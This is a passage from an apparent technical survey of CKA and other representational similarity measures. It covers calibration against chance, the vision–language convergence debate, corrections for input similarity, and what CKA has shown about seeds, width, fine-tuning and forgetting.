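With more examples, the shuffled scores vary less, so smaller similarities become significant. For 10,000 examples, the typical chance deviation of debiased CKA is 0.00014 by the formula in the last section. A debiased CKA of 0.001 would be seven times as large and almost certainly significant, even though the two layers would have almost nothing in common.

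The p-value measures the evidence for any similarity at all, so a paper needs to report the size of the similarity separately. Gröger and colleagues propose a **calibrated score** that combines the two:

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

Here s is the observed score and τ is a threshold near the top of the shuffled scores. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores, counting the observed one. Any score at or below τ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

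Dividing by 1 − τ matters when two wide layers share a real signal. Suppose two layers of 4,096 independent units have a true CKA of 0.25, and a researcher measures them on 1,024 examples. Biased CKA would be about 0.85, and shuffled data would score about 0.80. The difference is only 0.05, but dividing it by 1 − τ, which is 0.20 here, recovers the true value. Gröger and colleagues proved that, with the number of examples fixed, biased CKA in a case like this approaches 1 as the layers widen, whatever the true value.

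The calibrated score works for any similarity index with a known maximum, including those with no debiased version. Computing it for CKA takes little time, because each shuffle only reorders an existing Gram matrix. On one older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. But Xiong and colleagues point out that a better zero point doesn't correct the errors that come from observing only some of the inputs or neurons.

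### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. This favours deep models, because the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared. Two 2-layer models have 4 layer pairs, while two 128-layer models have 16,384. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models over this range of depths, with eight times as many units as examples, and found that the highest CKA score rose with depth.

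The highest CKA score across many layer pairs is inflated by chance, even if each pair's score is calibrated first. Gröger and colleagues therefore include the step of taking the maximum in the permutation test. They apply the same shuffle of the inputs to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every layer pair and record the highest. Repeating this shows how high the maximum gets by chance. Statisticians have used this method since the 1990s for other problems with many comparisons.

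### Do vision and language models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some models train on images and others on text. Their main evidence came from measuring neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. When they used CKA instead, they found only a weak trend.

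Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 pairs with 17 vision models and 12 language models, which makes 204 combinations. They took the highest score over all layer pairs, as Huh and colleagues had done, and measured how strongly it correlated with the language model's performance:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
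| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neighbour overlap barely changes because its chance level is about k/n for k neighbours and n examples, regardless of the width of the layers. With ten neighbours and 1,024 examples, the chance level is only about 0.01.

All 204 combinations were significant under both kinds of measure, so the vision and language models have something in common. The dispute is over whether the similarity grows as the models improve. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which examples are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

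### Is the surviving agreement local?

A query's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 may not be very close to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 query images but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. For a picture of a car, the vision model's neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. When the researchers instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap held steady. They concluded that the models share broad categories rather than fine detail.

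Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region of a larger collection. But the fall also reflects a real difference between the models in which items are close neighbours. As the set of captioned photographs grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between language models that differed only in their seed stayed flat.

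*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raised the different objection that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA doesn't separate local structure from global structure, because CKA also depends on exact distances and neighbour overlap ignores them. The paper used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the examples, as the basis for a global measure that ignores exact distances too. After the same calibration, the share of links that two models' trees had in common also rose with model size. Across the 204 combinations, this share had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

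A correlation that high suggests that the two measures capture much the same thing. Shi and colleagues explain that a minimum spanning tree always links each example to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this number grew with model size.

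Stronger evidence about distances comes from You and colleagues, who gave each shared neighbour or link less credit when its length differed between the two models. With a setting that removes about 60% of the credit for a 10% difference, the scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, but the trend with model size also became flatter.

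### When CKA and neighbour overlap disagree

Two models can rank every distance in the same order and still have a low CKA. Suppose distances in the second model increase with those in the first but level off. Every example has the same nearest neighbours in both models, so neighbour overlap is perfect. If the levelling-off starts at very short distances, the second model's Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, as it is for an RBF kernel with a very small bandwidth. CKA is then about √(γ/(n − 1)), where γ is the participation ratio of the first model and n is the number of examples. For 1,001 examples and a participation ratio of 10, CKA is about 0.1.

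Different training methods could produce such a pair of models. Contrastive learning trains a network to place matching items close together and other items further apart. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive methods in an idealized setting and proved that, with enough data, both learn to rank the distances between items in the same order. But one method's distances are a levelled-off version of the other's, so the CKA between the two models stays below 1 however much data they train on.

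This explanation doesn't seem to apply to the real models. Shi and colleagues compared the distances in 136 pairs of vision and language models, after allowing for a change of scale and an added constant. A nonlinear transformation that preserved the order of the distances explained only about a further 0.1% of the mismatch in a typical pair, so the mismatch comes mostly from differences in that order.

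### Whether calibration removed a real trend

The main defence of global convergence is about how the best layer pair's score is calibrated. The chance level of CKA depends on each layer's participation ratio, according to the formula for the average shuffled score, so it differs between layers. The threshold for the best score is close to the highest chance level of any layer pair, even if the best real match is in layers with a low chance level.

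Suppose a small model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.30 and its highest chance level is 0.05, while a larger model's values are 0.35 and 0.15. The calibrated scores are about 0.26 and 0.24, so the larger model now appears less similar to the vision model than the small one does. One high-dimensional layer can cause this reversal even if it isn't part of the best match.

Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. They measured the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA with a vision model, averaged over the 17 vision models:

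| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster with model size than the threshold did. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through each model or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They concluded that global convergence is still an open question.

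Their results don't establish convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be significant. The direction of the trend also depended on whether they clipped extreme activation values before scaling each example to the same length, as Huh and colleagues had. Without the clipping, both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer fell as the BLOOMZ models grew.

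The results for debiased CKA are also hard to reconcile. Its chance average is zero for every layer, so calibration should change little, and in these four families it moved the trend by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues saw the trend fall from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. They pooled models from different families and ranked them by performance, while Shi and colleagues compared sizes within a family. This may explain some of the difference.

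Researchers also disagree about why wider models have higher CKA. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that the behaviour of random matrices explains it, because real representations are highly structured. They model a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of an object. In a wider layer, these directions can be closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less and different models' tables of similarities become more alike. In 30 models, they found the directions were closer to perpendicular in wider representations. Part of the rise in CKA with width could therefore reflect genuine similarity between models.

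Their model may also explain why networks agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them. Objects that share many attributes are close together in any good network, but the strength of each attribute varies between networks, which changes the distances.

Model width may affect CKA less than either side assumes. When Shi and colleagues reduced every model's representations to 128 principal components, the trend in BLOOMZ's CKA above the chance average hardly changed at fixed layers.

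### Similarity that comes from the inputs

A permutation test can't show whether training made two networks alike. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random ResNets by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of a trained ResNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. Such a small sample inflates both scores, but it doesn't explain why the random networks scored higher.

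The random networks score so high because a layer with random weights roughly preserves the similarities among its inputs. If two photographs have similar pixels, they also have similar activations in both networks. For two untrained linear layers with p units each, the true CKA is about p/(p + γ + 1), where γ is the participation ratio of the inputs, by a calculation like the one for noise in the last section. With 1,000 units, that is 0.99 when the ratio is 10 but only 0.09 when it is 10,000.

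Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to unrelated random networks and got a calibrated CKA of zero. This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues, but the formula may explain it. Random inputs can vary in many independent directions, which leaves little structure for the networks to preserve. Photographs vary mostly in a few directions, such as overall brightness.

Cui and colleagues remove the inputs' contribution by regression:

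1. Compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the inputs themselves, for example from the pixels.
2. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits K, which is α = ⟨K₀, K⟩/⟨K₀, K₀⟩, and subtract αK₀ from K. Do the same for L.
3. Set any negative eigenvalues of the two remainders to zero, so that both are valid Gram matrices again.
4. Compute CKA from the results.

In the example with X and Y, if the inputs contain only the strong pattern that separates examples 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, subtracting it leaves only the weak pattern in each representation. The weak patterns are unrelated, so the score falls from 0.99 to 0. Rotation and overall scaling still don't affect the adjusted score. In the ResNet example, it was lower for the random networks (0.43) than for the trained and fine-tuned ones (0.72), as expected.

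Cui and colleagues compared the two scores in several tests:

| Test | CKA | Adjusted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs that scored clearly above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of cases where a noisier copy of a network scored clearly lower, across 19 kinds of corrupted image | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of the training data, images | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of the training data, text | −0.23 | 0.72 |
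| Rank correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

Each trained pair in the top row consisted of a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on CIFAR-10. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, the adjusted score identified all 50 pairs, while ordinary CKA identified none. Neither score identified any in the last four blocks. This may be because the deeper layers of the two networks really differ, since the data sets contain different classes.

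The largest gain was on text. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected it to change more for languages further from English. Ordinary CKA tended to give the opposite order. They measured each change on text in the fine-tuning language, and the structure of that text affected the score. The comparison covers only four languages, so the correlation of 0.72 is weaker evidence than it looks. The gain in predicting accuracy on corrupted images was too small to matter in practice.

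The adjustment assumes that the inputs add a fixed multiple of their own similarities to each layer, which is more plausible for early layers than for late ones. The adjustment can also remove too much, since a network may preserve some of the inputs' similarities because they are useful for its task. Cui and colleagues expect it to make little difference when a study compares networks on a single data set, and they advise against it in neuroscience studies where input structure is itself of interest.

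### Choosing a control

Shuffled rows and untrained networks control for different things:

| Control | What stays the same | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the rows | Sample size, width and each layer's variances | The match is not due to chance |
| Shuffle rows only within each class | The same, plus the differences between classes | The layers agree on more than the classes |
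| Use untrained networks | The inputs and the design of the network | Training made the networks more alike |

Shuffling rows within each class is a restricted shuffle of the kind Gröger and colleagues describe. It suits image classifiers because networks trained on the same labels will separate the same classes even if their representations have nothing else in common.

The score of untrained networks can't serve as a zero point the way a score on shuffled data can, because training can lower CKA even while two networks learn some of the same things. This happens when training moves their representations away from the similarity structure of the inputs, which is probably why the trained and fine-tuned ResNets scored below the random ones. Subtracting the untrained score would make their similarity negative, so it is better to report both scores side by side.

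The result also depends on how the researcher makes the untrained network. Cui and colleagues drew new random weights for their main test and shuffled a trained network's weights for another test. Shuffling keeps the overall spread of the weights, so it separates the effect of their arrangement from that of their size.

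## What has CKA shown about layers across seeds, architectures and fine-tuning?

Many of the best-known CKA results date from before researchers routinely debiased their scores or compared them with untrained networks. A second method supported some of these results from the start. The sample size, the inputs and the largest components can help readers judge how much of the other results is likely to hold.

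### Seeds, width and depth

Kornblith and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on small image networks with biased linear CKA, mostly on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. At each of several widths, they compared ten networks trained from different seeds. CKA between networks approached 1 as width increased, and early layers reached high scores at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. Narrow networks are therefore not just noisy copies of wide ones, because independent noise would make two narrow networks less similar to each other than to a wide one.

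Sampling bias probably changes this result very little. The formula for the average shuffled score gives only about 0.01 for two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 100 on 10,000 images.

Shared inputs are a bigger concern because the formula for two untrained linear layers, p/(p + γ + 1), also rises with the width p. If the inputs have a participation ratio γ of 10, two random layers have a CKA of 0.59 at 16 units and 0.96 at 256 units. Some of the agreement between wide networks, especially in their early layers, could therefore exist before training. The width experiment compared only trained networks, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from training.

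Morcos and colleagues had found the same trend toward greater similarity in wider networks with CCA in 2018, and Ciernik and colleagues note that theories of infinitely wide networks predict it. The CCA result is weak confirmation, because chance CCA scores also rise with width.

The ten or so dimensions that two seeds shared in the last pooling layer could mean that the networks agreed only about each image's class. Kornblith and colleagues tested this on a similar network by computing CKA separately for the images of each class and averaging the ten scores. The average was close to CKA on all the images, so the networks also agreed on how to arrange images within a class. Each class has only 1,000 test images, but a sample that small would raise the score of unrelated layers only to about 0.1 at a participation ratio of 100.

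The depth experiment started from a ten-layer network without shortcut connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% with 18 layers, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half the layers closely resembled the last one.

Kornblith and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer. In the shallower networks, probe accuracy kept improving with depth, but in the 66-layer network it stopped improving less than halfway through. The later layers therefore added nothing useful for the task, regardless of why their CKA was high. A 62-layer ResNet did not have this problem. In comparisons between networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers seemed to fit between the shallower network's layers.

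### Networks trained on different data

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, again using the biased estimator. On the test images of both data sets, the networks had similar early layers but different late ones. Scores between trained and untrained networks were much lower, which suggests that training produced most of the similarity.

The first layer is a partial exception. According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, the CKA between trained and untrained first layers was slightly above 0.8 in the 2019 experiments. A high score between two trained first layers is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

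Cui and colleagues compared ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks and showed that correcting for the inputs strengthens the finding in slightly deeper layers.

The amount of training data matters more for higher layers than for lower ones. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues trained copies of two vision transformers on parts of JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and compared them with copies trained on all of it. With 3% of the data, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the models trained on the full collection. The higher layers needed much more data to become as similar, especially in the larger transformer.

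Linear probes gave related evidence without using CKA. Probes for ImageNet classes on the middle layers of large transformers were about 30 percentage points more accurate when the transformers had been trained on JFT-300M than when they had been trained on ImageNet alone. This shows that more data improves the middle layers, but it doesn't directly test how early each layer settles.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

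Raghu and colleagues' comparison of a ResNet with a vision transformer, described earlier, used minibatch CKA, which relies on the debiased HSIC estimator. They drew 10,240 images, split them into batches of 1,024 and averaged over 20 repeats. Batches as small as 128 and samples as small as 2,560 images gave much the same results, so small-sample bias is unlikely to explain their findings.

Early and late layers were much more alike in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, whose heat map split into separate stages. The lowest 60 or so layers of a ResNet-50 matched about 25 layers of one transformer, and the lowest 100 layers of a ResNet-152 matched about 30 of a larger one. These counts include intermediate steps, as in other heat maps.

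Raghu and colleagues looked for the reasons in two parts of the transformer's design. The first is attention, which lets each patch of the image use information from other patches. In the first block, some attention heads attend mainly to nearby patches and others to distant ones. The researchers computed CKA between groups of these heads and the early layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as the average distance over which the heads attended grew, which makes sense because an early convolutional layer can use only nearby pixels.

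The second part is the shortcut connections, which both transformers and ResNets have. Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio between the size of the activations arriving through each shortcut and the size of those the layer computed. This ratio was much larger in the transformer than in a ResNet-50. They then trained transformers without the shortcuts in one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

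The experiment shows that shortcuts cause the uniform heat map. It doesn't show that early and late layers represent every image in nearly the same way, because a few large components could pass through the shortcuts and dominate the score. The measurements on DINOv2 showed that some vision transformers do have such components.

Raghu and colleagues also used CKA to test whether a transformer preserves information about where things are in an image. They compared the activations for a single patch position in the final block with the pixels of every patch in the input. For positions away from the edge, the best match was the input patch at the same position. The match was much less precise in a ResNet and in a transformer trained to classify from the average of all its patches.

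Probes supported this result. A classifier given only one patch position did poorly on the standard transformer, which classifies from one special token, but did well on the transformer trained to classify from the average of its positions, because every position there held information about the whole image.

### Recurrent networks with different geometry and similar dynamics

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four designs of recurrent network, each with two types of unit, on three small tasks. Both SVCCA and standard linear CKA grouped the networks by design and by type of unit, although all the networks had learned their tasks well.

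The researchers got a different result when they searched each network for fixed points, which are states that stay the same from one step to the next if the input doesn't change. In one task the network had to remember three values, each +1 or −1, which gives eight possible combinations. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, and a set of unstable ones that steered its state from one memory to another.

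One study compared networks by recording how often a small push away from one fixed point led to each of the others. These transition frequencies were very similar across designs. On a task that required adding up a noisy signal, all the designs again used much the same method, but the simplest computed the sum along one direction while the others spread the computation over many. CKA would treat that spread as a difference, even though the networks compute the same sum.

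Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that trained and untrained networks with the same type of unit could be more alike than two trained networks with different types. In these experiments, the geometry of the activations depended more on the type of unit than on whether the network could do the task. They used SVCCA, not CKA, but the warning applies to CKA too because it also compares the geometry of activations.

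### Optimizers and training objectives

In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar used biased CKA to compare each layer with itself at many points during training. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for up to 4,000 epochs, long after the networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly. Bright squares in the heat maps marked periods when a layer changed little.

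Most layers in the transformer moved from one period to the next at the same time, while layers in the ResNet changed at different times. The periods were more distinct with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

Sharon and Dar link the periods, in order, to learning general features, memorizing unusual or mislabelled images, and changing further after the network fits all the training images. The evidence for the first boundary is partly circular, because they placed it by hand with the help of the CKA maps. The second is more independent, since it marks the point where training error fell below 0.001.

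They also found that under Adam, the first layer of a sufficiently wide convolutional network drifted back towards its random starting state late in training. To check this, they trained linear probes on the layer at different epochs and measured how often two probes agreed on points from 500 planes through the space of images. The probes also showed the layer moving back towards its starting state, but only temporarily, and they detected more change in the layer than CKA had. The drift disappeared when the researchers effectively turned off Adam's adjustment of step sizes, which suggests that the optimizer caused it.

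Among trained models, the training objective seems to matter more than the design. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested whether vision models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. For each pair of datasets, it correlated the model pairs' CKA scores on one with their scores on the other. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ranking of model pairs on one dataset predicts the ranking on another fairly well, but not perfectly.

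Consistency across data sets was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for pairs that combined a model trained on labels with one trained on images and captions. Models trained on captions were the most similar to one another. Whether a model was a transformer or a convolutional network made little difference, and size had a modest effect. Aircraft photographs and medical images often gave different rankings from the other data sets.

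RBF CKA and RSA gave average similarities that correlated highly with those from linear CKA, but both measures are closely related to linear CKA, so this is only a partial check. The effect of the training objective is also hard to separate from that of the training data, because the models trained on the largest datasets were all caption models.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuned networks tend to resemble one another if they start from the same weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) fine-tuned image networks on chest X-rays and on pictures such as clip art and quick drawings. Two networks that began from the same pretrained weights made similar mistakes, and their features were more alike, as measured by CKA, than those of networks trained from random weights. This similarity probably reflects their common starting point, and it doesn't show that separate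 training runs converge on one solution.

How much fine-tuning changes a network depends on how different the new data are from the old. Cui and colleagues compared networks before and after fine-tuning on photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings. The rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the old and new data was 0.80, and it rose to 0.90 when they corrected CKA for similarity among the inputs. The same correction reversed the pattern on text, as described earlier.

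Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find where in a network catastrophic forgetting occurs. Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp drop in performance on one task after a network trains on another. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained three kinds of image network on them in sequence. They also built a harder case from CIFAR-100, in which the broad categories stayed the same but the kinds of object within them changed.

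In both cases, CKA between a layer before and after the second task stayed high near the input and fell near the output. The difference in scores could mislead if early and late layers had different amounts of bias, but two further experiments didn't use CKA at all:

- **Freezing:** the researchers fixed the lowest layers during the second task. The network still learned that task about as well, so it had little need to change those layers.
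- **Resetting:** after the second task, they restored some layers to their earlier weights. Restoring the highest layers recovered much more accuracy on the first task than restoring the lowest.

Ramasesh and colleagues also tested two common remedies for forgetting: penalizing changes to weights that mattered for the old task, and mixing old examples into the new training. As they strengthened either remedy, CKA rose most in the higher layers. But they describe another method that prevents forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in those layers. A low CKA therefore shows where a network changed, but a test such as resetting is needed to show that the change caused the forgetting.

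Zhao and colleagues compared OLMo2-32B before and after instruction training and also found that late layers changed most, although CKA fell only to about 0.94. That result relies only on CKA, and because large components dominate the score, a small fall could hide larger changes in other components.

The fine-tuning method can matter as much as the layer. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a new task to Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

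The researchers chose models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Both scores are CKNNA, which applies CKA's formula only to pairs of examples that are near neighbours in both models, so they aren't comparable with the CKA score of 0.94 for OLMo2-32B.

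Reinforcement learning also changed the model less on other tests. At the same level of new skill, it preserved old skills much better on general benchmarks. Still, the size of the change in activations was a poor predictor of forgetting. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, it explained 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence.

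Shenfeld and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning to answers chosen to keep that shift as small as possible. In the small experiment, this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the learning method.

### Language models of different sizes and families

*Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) tests for estimator bias by comparing two Pythia language models, which have 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters and 24 layers each. On 16,000 tokens per layer, corresponding layers had an average CKA of 0.898 with both the biased and debiased estimators. When the smaller model was untrained, the debiased average was 0.057.

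The match between individual layers was much less clear. Layers 4 to 22 nearly all had scores close to 1 with one another, so CKA couldn't tell which layer in one model corresponds to which in the other. Debiasing doesn't help because sample size isn't the cause. A likely cause is a dominant direction created by a few extreme tokens, since Pythia models develop one early in training and this comparison included every token position.

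The same paper also reports how well the larger model's activations predict the smaller one's. On new data, a rotation with one overall change of scale explained 72% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 84%. The two models therefore share a good deal of structure that a linear map can recover, though both percentages, like CKA, give the most weight to high-variance directions.

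*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite effect of training. Untrained models appeared more alike than trained ones at the middle layers, under both CKA and a rotation-based measure. The paper attributes this to a few units with very large activations, which have more influence in trained models.

The two results are compatible, since only one model in the Pythia test was untrained. Two untrained models can resemble each other because both preserve the similarities in their inputs. If the scores were not debiased, sampling bias could add to the effect, because untrained models spread their variance over more components and so score higher by chance.

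This reversal also makes the study's comparison of designs hard to interpret. CKA ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between three models that process text from left to right, but was at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5's encoder, which processes text in both directions. The difference in design may explain the lower scores, but a rank-based measure gave inconclusive results.

CKA comparisons between model families are more convincing when a measure with different weaknesses agrees with them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used debiased CKA to compare how language models relate the same set of words. It left out pairs from the same family, which share training text and methods. Replacing CKA with the overlap of each word's ten nearest neighbours gave the same ordering of similarity across depth and model size.

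The standard formula is still used where its bias could matter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used it to compare all 91 pairs of 14 language models, based on their activations at the last token of 800 problems. Permutation tests ruled out chance for the main comparisons, but they don't remove the bias from the scores. When a study sorts problems into groups by difficulty, models could seem to agree more on a smaller group only because it has fewer problems. For unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 20, biased CKA averages about 0.03 on 800 problems and 0.20 on a group of 100.

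Small-sample bias is a particular problem for the tests for copied models described earlier. One of them, REEF, uses only 200 samples, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. With 200 samples, two layers of 4,096 units whose activations were random noise would have a biased CKA of about 0.95. Real layers would usually score lower, but a high score alone is poor evidence of copying.

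The gap that Wang and colleagues found between prompt and generated text shows that the choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of estimator. Two correct studies of the same model can therefore report different results.

Researchers also use high similarity between neighbouring layers to decide which ones to remove. The mixed results for RoBERTa and LLaMA2-7B, described earlier, support using CKA to find candidates, but researchers still have to test the smaller model to see how much accuracy it loses.

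### Sorting the findings

CKA findings about where a network changes have generally held up better than findings about how similar two models are. Researchers can often test differences between layers by changing the network. Comparisons between models depend more on the value of the CKA score, which is sensitive to the sample, the inputs and a few large components.

| Finding | Further evidence | Status |
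|---|---|---|
| The extra layers of a 66-layer plain network add nothing | Probes | Confirmed |
| Forgetting in image networks happens mostly in late layers | Freezing and resetting layers | Confirmed |
| Shortcuts carry early representations through vision transformers | Size of the shortcut's contribution | Confirmed |
| Recurrent networks differ in geometry according to their design | SVCCA | Confirmed, though their dynamics are similar |
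| Early layers agree at smaller widths than late ones | None independent of CKA | Rests on CKA |
| Half of a ResNet matches a quarter of a vision transformer | None for the exact match | Rests on CKA |
| The training objective shapes similarity more than the design | RBF CKA and RSA | Rests on CKA and its relatives |
| Networks trained on different images share early layers | CKA adjusted for inputs | Stronger after correction, except in the first layer |
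| Fine-tuning changes a multilingual model less for more distant languages | CKA adjusted for inputs | Reversed |
| Unrelated language models have similar representations | Debiased CKA on random data | Much weaker |
| Vision and language models grow more alike with size | Calibrated CKA | Disputed |

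## Does a high or low score say how networks behave?

The formula for CKA doesn't guarantee that two layers with a high score do the same job, or that two layers with a low score do different ones. Suppose two classifiers give the same outputs for every picture, except that one swaps the columns for "cat" and "dog". The swap only reorders the features, so the CKA between their outputs is exactly 1, even though they disagree about every cat and every dog. Klabunde and colleagues use a similar case to explain why measures like CKA are unsuitable for comparing outputs.

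They also explain that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ somewhere, unless the whole difference arises in the final classification step. However, networks with different representations can still behave the same way.

### Deleting components until accuracy falls

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, gradually removed information from a representation and recorded when each index detected the removal. They deleted the principal components of a 768-unit layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

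To decide whether a change in the score was meaningful, one study compared it with the typical difference between BERT models trained from different seeds. It counted a deletion as detected once the score changed by more than that. With nothing deleted, the probe on the last layer was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
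|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The principal-component form of CKA explains the result. Deleting components leaves the others unchanged, so the CKA between the full and reduced representations is

√(Σλ² over the kept components / Σλ² over all components)

Suppose the variances of the 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The top 23 components, or 3% of them, hold 52% of the variance but 97% of the sum of the squared variances. Deleting the other 745 components therefore leaves CKA at 0.99. The Procrustes cosine, which doesn't square the variances, falls to 0.72.

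PWCCA detected the deletions soonest, but it was also very sensitive to the seed. It scored layer 7 of one BERT model as less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer of the first model. CKA did better on this test, scoring the two seventh layers as more similar than layers 4 and 7 or layers 7 and 10 of a single model.

Ding and colleagues then turned both tests into a more general one. From a set of representations, they picked the one with the best performance on some task. They measured how far each of the others was from it, both in performance and according to each index, and computed the rank correlation between the two differences:

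| What varied | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
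| Seed of a ResNet | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | not computed |

Of the three indices, CKA best tracked the large differences in performance between layers, but it was the worst at tracking those caused by deleting components or changing the fine-tuning seed. The 100 models in the third row had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three indices detected some of that difference using only activations on ordinary sentences. In the last three rows, none of the indices predicted performance on unusual inputs well.

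### The score as an average over random tasks

CKA does have a precise connection to what a later layer could compute. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA is the average agreement between simple readouts of two layers over random tasks. A task here is a list z of n target values, one for each example. A readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units, Xw, that tries to reproduce those values. The weights w maximize

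zᵀXw/n − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards a match with the targets, and the second penalizes large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The proof takes four steps, with X and Y centered:

1. The best weights are w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the readout from X is XXᵀz/(nb), or Kz/(nb).
2. The readout from Y is Lz/(nb) by the same argument. The dot product of the two readouts, zᵀKLz/(nb)², measures how well they agree on this task.
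3. Now average over random tasks in which each target has a variance of 1 and targets for different examples are uncorrelated. The average agreement is tr(KL)/(nb)².
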